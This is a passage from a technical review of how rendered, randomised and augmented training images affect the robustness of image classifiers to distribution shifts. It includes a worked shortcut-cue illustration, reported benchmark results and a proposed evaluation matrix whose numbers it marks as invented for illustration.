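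Variety in shape mattered more in this experiment. Halving the number of 3D models lowered the score from 28.9 to 23.5, a larger difference than any in the table. The network had already learned the classes' colours and surfaces from photographs, so the renders did not need to supply them. That explains why the same missing cues did more harm when AlexNet had trained only on ImageNet. The result is also limited evidence about training on renders, because the invariance came from photographs.

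Stronger evidence against realism comes from *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, April 2026), a study of driving scenes. The researchers trained networks to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, a task called segmentation. They used images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V for training and three sets of street photographs for testing. They repainted the game images in the styles of other pictures, which changes colours and textures but leaves the layout of the scene mostly intact.

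Repainting the game images in the styles of 10,000 paintings raised a ResNet-18's average score from 23.1 to 32.5 out of 100. Using styles from the street photographs gave smaller gains, although it should have brought the game images closer to the test images. The complexity of the paintings' textures made almost no difference, with scores between 32.1 and 32.2 at all three levels.

The number of styles made a large difference. Repainting with 15 styles was not clearly better than ordinary colour jitter. Making three repainted versions of each image from those 15 styles helped less than making one version from a pool of 10,000. Combining the large pool with several versions per image, some unaltered images and colour jitter raised the score to 34.4.

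When Eisenhardt and colleagues paired a ResNet-50 with a more modern segmentation method, colour jitter alone raised the score from 31.5 to 37.9, and their full recipe raised it to 40.7. For a vision transformer, jitter added only 1.3 points and the full recipe 4.9. As in Tang and Jia's experiments, changing pixel values after rendering was an easy way to improve accuracy on photographs, but the gain depended on the network.

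This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism. Repainting a game image in the style of a street photograph doesn't make it look like a photograph, because the method matches average colour and contrast in a network's features and leaves the cars and buildings with their simplified shapes. Paintings also vary more than street photographs do, so using them added variety as well as reducing realism.

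Ma and colleagues' comparison also mixes realism with variety, but in the opposite way, because the 3D-DST pictures are both more realistic and more varied than plain renders. Each 3D model in a plain render keeps its original surface, whereas 3D-DST can give the same bus many colours and materials. Without the language model's descriptions, which add further variety, DeiT-S reached 87.82% on photographs, only slightly above the 87.50% for plain renders inside 3D environments. With the descriptions, it reached 88.96%. Most of the advantage over those renders therefore appeared only when the descriptions made the pictures more varied.

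Variety could explain the better result in both studies, while realism could explain only the 3D-DST result. Other findings also suggest that variety matters more than realism. Tobin and colleagues' random checkerboards were enough for locating objects on a real table, and simulated camera flaws made the gallery renders less useful. The exception is lighting that matches the surroundings, which helped DeiT-S even though the 3D environments offered only 100 different backgrounds.

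A better experiment would vary realism and variety independently. Researchers would render the same buses from the same angles with four sets of surfaces: a few realistic ones, many realistic ones, a few arbitrary ones and many arbitrary ones. They would train one classifier on each set of renders plus the same photographs, then test all four on OOD-CV's unusual poses and textures. Comparing the classifiers trained on equally varied surfaces would show how much realism adds.

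## Effects on shifts that were not varied

Adding renders of buses from every side is meant to make a classifier depend less on viewpoint. In use, many photographs will be unusual in other ways, such as showing a bus in snow or on a beach. Training on varied viewpoints can raise or lower accuracy on these, depending on which cues the classifier relied on before and which it still relies on afterward.

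### An illustration with three cues

This illustration uses calculated numbers, not experimental results. A classifier has to tell buses from camels using three cues: shape, light and background. In the training photographs, buses mostly stand on roads in grey light and camels on sand in bright sun. Light and background are therefore shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label in training but may not elsewhere.

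Let the label y be +1 for a bus and −1 for a camel, with both equally common. Each cue is the label plus noise:

x_i = y + e_i

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each cue has a squared signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Because the cues are equally reliable, the best classifier adds them and answers "bus" if the sum is positive. If it uses k cues, the sum has a standard deviation of √k, and

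Accuracy = Φ(m / √k)

Here m is the number of cues that point to the correct class minus the number that point to the wrong one, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

In distribution, all three cues point to the correct class, so accuracy is Φ(3/√3) = Φ(1.73) = 95.8%. A shortcut is reversed when it points to the wrong class, as the background does for a camel on a road. With one shortcut reversed, m = 2 − 1 = 1 and accuracy is Φ(1/√3) = Φ(0.58) = 71.8%.

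Now suppose the researcher retrains the classifier on images with random light. Light no longer predicts the label, so the best classifier ignores it and adds only shape and background. Its accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41) = 92.1%, both in distribution and when the light reverses. When the background reverses, it cancels out the shape, so m = 0 and accuracy falls to Φ(0) = 50%, the same as guessing.

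| Test images | Accuracy with nothing randomised (%) | Light randomised (%) | Light and background randomised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 95.8 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Light reverses | 71.8 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Background reverses | 71.8 | 50.0 | 84.1 |
| Both reverse | 28.2 | 50.0 | 84.1 |

The retrained classifier gives the background the same weight as before. It does worse on a camel on a sunny road because the bright light used to help the shape outweigh the road, and now only the shape counts against it. A benchmark that mixed the two single reversals equally would hide these effects, since average accuracy over them falls only from 71.8% to 71.1%.

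The result is different if the two shortcuts are one feature. Suppose the classifier's only cues are shape and the picture's overall colour, which reflects both light and background and is grey for buses and yellow for camels. Its accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% in distribution and 50% when a change of light or background reverses the colour cue. Randomising the light makes overall colour unpredictive, so the retrained classifier relies on shape alone and scores Φ(1) = 84.1% in every test. It loses 8 points in distribution but gains 34 under each shift, even though the background was not varied in training.

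Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives the harmful effect in a more general model, where shortcuts can have different strengths. For an image that shows the object clearly, the classifier computes

M = strength of the object cue + strengths of shortcuts that point the right way − strengths of shortcuts that point the wrong way

Only the shortcuts that training did not randomise count towards M, and the classifier is right if M is above zero. Randomising a shortcut that favoured the correct class lowers M, which can turn a correct answer into an error. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support and uses it to explain the "Whac-a-Mole" effect that Li and colleagues documented in 2023. In that effect, reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut makes it more vulnerable to another.

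In this model, randomising more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst case, when all the remaining shortcuts point the wrong way. The bottom row of the table shows the same pattern. Randomising every shortcut isn't always necessary. If the object cue has strength 3 and two shortcuts have strength 2 each, M is −1 in the worst case, and randomising either shortcut raises it to 1.

In Alavi's simulations, the model correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall in 99.4% of cases. When only half the training examples had randomised shortcuts, 35% of the predicted losses appeared. Similarly, a classifier trained on equal parts renders and ordinary photographs probably keeps some reliance on the varied factor, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm of varying it. Alavi also reports the predicted pattern in deep networks, using edited images rather than renders. In one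 test, a ResNet-18 distinguished cats from dogs in photographs with added shortcuts such as a corner patch and a colour tint.

### Colour jitter and pose in ImageNet-X

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) looked for spill-over to shifts that were not varied, but its training images were photographs with edited pixels, not renders. Leinberger bases his warning about colour jitter on this study, which he dates to 2022.

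The researchers first recorded how ImageNet photographs vary. Trained annotators saw each photograph beside three typical images of its class, which were those that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. They marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, background, colour, texture, darker light or another object in the way, made the photograph different. They also described the difference in words. One annotator labelled each image, and the annotations cover all 50,000 validation images and 12,000 training images. Because annotators marked pose and background for about 80% of the validation images, the researchers used the written description to choose one main factor for each image.

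They then compared the mistakes of some 2,200 models using an error ratio:

Error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

A ratio above 1 means the factor is harder than average for that model. For example, a vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual breed or type within the class). The models mostly shared the same weaknesses, whatever their architecture or training method. These shared weaknesses may partly reflect errors in ImageNet's labels, which were also less accurate for the factors with high ratios.

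Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 many times, changing only the strength of one augmentation and the random seed. The table summarises the effects they describe.

| Augmentation | Error ratio fell for | Error ratio rose for |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | Pose, partial view, pattern | Subcategory, small objects |
| Colour jitter | Colour, darker images, large objects | Pose |
| Gaussian blur | Texture, subcategory, colour | Pose |

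The jitter setting also included occasional greyscale conversion and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, so the effect on pose may not come from colour changes alone. The effect was small, with the pose ratio staying near 0.8.

The error ratio for a factor can rise even when the error rate for that factor falls. Suppose jitter lowers the overall error rate from 25% to 24% and the error rate for pose from 19.5% to 19.4%. The ratio for pose then rises from 0.78 to 0.81. If every image has exactly one main factor, the average of the ratios, weighted by the number of images, must equal 1, so an augmentation that lowers the ratio for colour must raise it for something else. ImageNet-X therefore shows that augmentation changes which images a classifier gets wrong, but we would need accuracy figures for each factor to establish that jitter makes it worse at recognising unusual poses.

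Pose changes are also milder in ImageNet-X than in the rendering studies. Pose was among the easiest factors in ImageNet-X, but it caused by far the largest drop in accuracy for Ibrahim and colleagues' models. ImageNet's photographs seldom show a bus from directly above, and the pose label includes objects that are merely in a different part of the frame.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

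Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) provide clearer evidence in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that robustness can be specific to the factors varied in training, because they report accuracy on each distortion. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, car and chair, and trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on, but training on one distortion sometimes slightly improved accuracy on others and sometimes reduced it.

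In the most striking failure, a network trained on either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on the other, although the two look similar to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

Training on a wider range of distortions did not make networks robust to a kind of noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on all the conditions except one of the two kinds of noise. Each did well on the eight conditions it was trained on but recognised only 11 to 14% of images with the unseen noise. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

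Heavy noise destroys fine detail in a way that a new camera angle does not, so these numbers may overstate how badly a classifier trained on varied viewpoints would do under new lighting. The networks were also trained on only about a fifth of ImageNet, without pretraining. But the result shows that learning to handle several kinds of variation does not automatically teach a network to handle a new one.

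### From edited images to natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to edited images carries over to unedited photographs from new sources. Their synthetic shifts are edits to existing pictures, such as blur, noise and simulated fog, and don't include renders. Their natural shifts include ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure.

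Across models, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05. Robustness to some corruptions, including brightness and blur, better predicted robustness to natural shifts, but models trained on those corruptions did not have substantial effective robustness on new sources of photographs. A correlation across models is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of training on a factor.

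The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections of photographs, though the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Taori and colleagues also trained models on fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. At these sizes, adding more images of the same kind raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

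*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) disputed the conclusion that edited images do not help with natural shifts. It compared several augmentations on new test sets, including artworks and cartoons (ImageNet-R), French shopfronts for models trained on North American ones, and clothes that differed from the training photographs in size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom. In the table, style transfer repaints photographs in the style of artworks, and DeepAugment distorts them by passing them through a damaged image-processing network. The first two columns give accuracy, and the last is a score out of 100 because one picture can show several garments.

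| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | French shopfronts | Shifted clothing photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 36.1 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 37.9 | 42.6 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 41.5 | 40.7 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 41.1 | 44.6 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 42.2 | 40.9 | 56.3 |

Style transfer and DeepAugment each raised accuracy on artworks by more than 5 points but lowered it on French shopfronts by more than 2. Both also lowered accuracy on North American shopfronts, by 2.7 and 3.3 points, so the loss may not be specific to France. AugMix raised accuracy on all three sets, but its gain on French shopfronts was small compared with the 29-point accuracy gap between the North American and French sets.

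For clothing, the augmentations raised the in-distribution score by about as much as the shifted score, so the gap did not narrow on average. Results on individual shifts suggest that an augmentation's resemblance to the test shift is an imperfect guide to its effect. Random erasing, which deletes rectangles from the training images to imitate occlusion, raised the score for heavily occluded clothes from 41.2 to 42.6, but style transfer raised it to 43.2. Style transfer also raised the score for garments that nobody was wearing from 50.5 to 58.4, but slightly lowered the score for garments that looked small in the picture.

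The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. The augmentations in both studies mainly change texture and fine detail, which are also the main differences between artworks and photographs. French shopfronts differ from North American ones in architecture, which these augmentations don't change. By the same reasoning, rendering buses in many materials could plausibly help a classifier recognize drawings of buses, but probably not foreign bus designs.

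### Whether any method wins everywhere

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, tested 19 methods in a more controlled way, training over 85,000 models on six datasets. For each dataset, they chose one attribute as the label and another as the nuisance factor. In one shift, the factor was correlated with the label in training. In another, some of its values were rare in training, and in a third, some were held out of training entirely.

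No method was best in every case. CycleGAN, a network that learns to change one attribute of an existing image, did best overall when the factor and the label were correlated. Pretraining on ImageNet did best when some values of the factor were rare, and was among the best for values held out of training. But on Camelyon17, a set of cell images from different hospitals, augmentation or an adversary like the one Wei and colleagues used did better than pretraining.

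Colour jitter reduced accuracy on Camelyon17 but was essential on two sets of simple coloured objects. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an augmentation helps when it imitates how images really vary, and that otherwise the model may waste capacity on variation that does not occur in real images. The same applies to varying a renderer's settings. Generalisation also depended on which attribute was the label. On a set of coloured shapes, every method generalised perfectly to held-out shapes when predicting colour, but not to held-out colours when predicting shape.

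These results are consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' finding. Pretraining and broad augmentation often help, but the size of the gain depends on the shift, so a gain on one test doesn't establish a similar gain on another.

### Newer tests on pretrained models

With current models, it is harder to say which factors are unvaried. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that older benchmarks define their shifts relative to ImageNet, while newer models learn from web-scale collections. In earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues, pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures raised one network's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.5% to 75.8%, but Instagram contains many artworks and cartoons, so ImageNet-R may not have been a shift for that network. Similarly, if CLIP handles snow well after fine-tuning on renders with varied viewpoints, it may have learned this from web photographs. Measuring spill-over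 from varied to unvaried factors therefore requires a comparison with the same model before fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning on unvaried renders.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large models did well on controlled datasets but were often less effective on real-world ones. Correlations between a nuisance factor and the label were harder to handle than other shifts, even several of them combined. In *OODBench* (2026), every vision-language model tested scored significantly lower on the harder shifted images than on in-distribution ones. The benchmark uses other models to select shifted images, which probably favours images that models in general find difficult.

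*Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) warns that retraining a large model to be invariant may degrade the features it already has, and reports that simpler methods can greatly increase invariance without fine-tuning. The paper concerns ordinary augmentations, but the risk of losing existing robustness applies equally to fine-tuning CLIP on renders. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025), also on ordinary augmentations, argues that generic ones often give disappointing results because they do not match the particular shift.

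### Penalising dependence on one factor

Rewarding invariance directly may also have side effects. Sarkar, in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, a small, unreviewed preprint from 2026, describes a method called SDRS. It uses generated images to find the factors a model depends on, then adds training images and a feature penalty to correct the problem. Sarkar measured dependence with the F-statistic:

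F = variation in the loss between settings of a factor / variation within each setting

F is about 1 when a factor has no effect. The task in the first experiment was to classify simple white shapes, and the task in the second was to label every pixel in artificial scenes containing three objects.

| Task | Factor | Targeted by the penalty | F before | F after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape classification | Horizontal position | Yes | 2.1 | 1.0 |
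| | Size | No | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| Pixel labelling | Background complexity | Yes | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| | Light direction | Yes | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| | Light intensity | No | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| | Camera angle | No | 2.2 | 134.5 |

Sarkar calls this "sensitivity transfer" and suggests that the network uses the capacity freed from one nuisance factor to respond to others. This mechanism would differ from the one in the illustration, where the weight of the remaining shortcut did not change.

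The F-statistic may exaggerate the effect. In the second experiment, the model's score rose from 0.948 to 0.998 out of 1, so there was much less loss left to vary. If variation within each setting fell to a sixtieth of its former size, F for camera angle would rise from 2.2 to 132 even if the camera's effect on the loss had not grown. The training images also changed along with the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused all of the rise in F.

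The accuracy figures are a more practical reason for caution. Training on the same added images gave 79.0% accuracy on shapes without the penalty and 75.1% with it. Drawing the same number of images at random from the full range of every factor gave 82.4 to 85.1%. Sarkar treats these results as an upper reference because the images came from the same balanced distribution as the test. Still, varying every factor leaves the network no fixed factor to exploit, and may be an easy precaution when a renderer can vary several at once.

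### When spill-over helps

Varying one factor can also improve robustness to another. Hendrycks and colleagues found that AugMix and DeepAugment together raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 19 points on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, although neither augmentation uses any of the benchmark's corruptions. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. These results are much better than those Geirhos and colleagues obtained on noise they had left out of training. The newer augmentations combine many random changes instead of applying one distortion at a time, which may make it harder for a network to learn to handle each distortion separately.

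*ForAug* (2025) comes closer to rendering. It separates objects from their backgrounds in ImageNet photographs and recombines them, which varies the background without a 3D model. Across ten models and five augmentation settings, it improved most models' ImageNet accuracy, by up to 6 points, and generally improved robustness to several shifts. Because ImageNet accuracy also rose, part of the gain under the other shifts may come from a general improvement in accuracy.

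Wei and colleagues' adversaries and Ruan and colleagues' training on difficult viewpoints also brought small gains on factors they did not target.

Varying one factor may improve accuracy on shifts that were not varied for at least three reasons. Two shifts may disturb the same feature, like the overall colour in the illustration. Varied images may be harder to memorise, which improves accuracy generally. Or the extra images may teach the classifier more about the objects. Only in the first case should the gain be limited to related shifts, so testing several shifts can help to distinguish it from the other two.

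### A test matrix

To test whether varying one factor also affects accuracy on other shifts, a researcher can train one classifier for each varied factor and test every classifier on several sets of photographs, each unusual in a different way. The results form a matrix with a row for each classifier and a column for each set of photographs. Each cell shows the difference in accuracy from a classifier trained with unvaried renders.

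The test columns in the matrix below follow OOD-CV's factors. None of the training sets varies the weather, so the weather column shows only the effect of varying other factors. The last column contains photographs with both an unusual pose and an unusual context because, as in the illustration, a classifier can lose accuracy when one shortcut reverses but gain accuracy when both do. The numbers are invented to show how to read the matrix.

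| Factor varied in training | Ordinary photographs | Unusual pose | Unusual texture | Unusual context | Unusual weather | Unusual pose and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 0 | +6 | 0 | −4 | 0 | +3 |
| Material | +3 | +3 | +4 | +3 | +3 | +4 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | +4 | +5 | 0 | +3 |
| All three | −1 | +6 | +5 | +5 | +1 | +9 |

Varying the viewpoint raises accuracy by 6 points on unusual poses but lowers it by 4 points in unusual contexts. The illustration shows the same pattern with light instead of viewpoint. The obvious remedy is to vary the background too, and the loss disappears when all three factors vary. If the background can't be varied, the renders may still be worthwhile. Ignoring photographs that are unusual in both ways, the gain outweighs the loss as long as unusual poses are more than two-thirds as common as unusual contexts.

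Varying the material raises accuracy by nearly the same amount on every test set, including ordinary photographs. The improvement is useful but isn't evidence that the classifier depends less on material. Effective robustness would probably be close to zero in every column.

Varying the background improves accuracy on images with unusual textures as well as unusual contexts, but not on images with unusual poses or weather. This suggests that the texture and context shifts involve a shared feature, such as fine surface patterns. If so, varying the material should help more with context than with pose or weather. It doesn't in this case, which is a reason to consider other explanations. For example, the background images may happen to contain many unusual textures.

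A row of zeros can mean that the classifier learned nothing new from the renders or that what it learned did not transfer to real images. Testing agreement on new renders distinguishes the two, because agreement rises only in the second case. If accuracy on unusual weather falls in every row, the varied renders may share a side effect, or the baseline classifier may have done unusually well by luck, which repeated training runs would help rule out.

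With about 1,400 photographs in a column and two classifiers that differ in correctness on 15% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1 point. A matrix of 24 cells will contain, on average, about one change of 2 points or more by chance alone. An unexpected result, such as the 4-point loss in unusual contexts, is worth confirming on new photographs before anyone tries to explain it.

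If the loss is real, pairs of renders that differ only in the background can help identify its cause. The researcher measures how much the classifier's logit for "bus" changes when a road replaces sand. If it changes no more than it did in the baseline classifier, the likely cause is that viewpoint no longer offsets a misleading background. If it changes more, relative to the logit's difference between buses and other objects, the classifier has come to rely more on the background.
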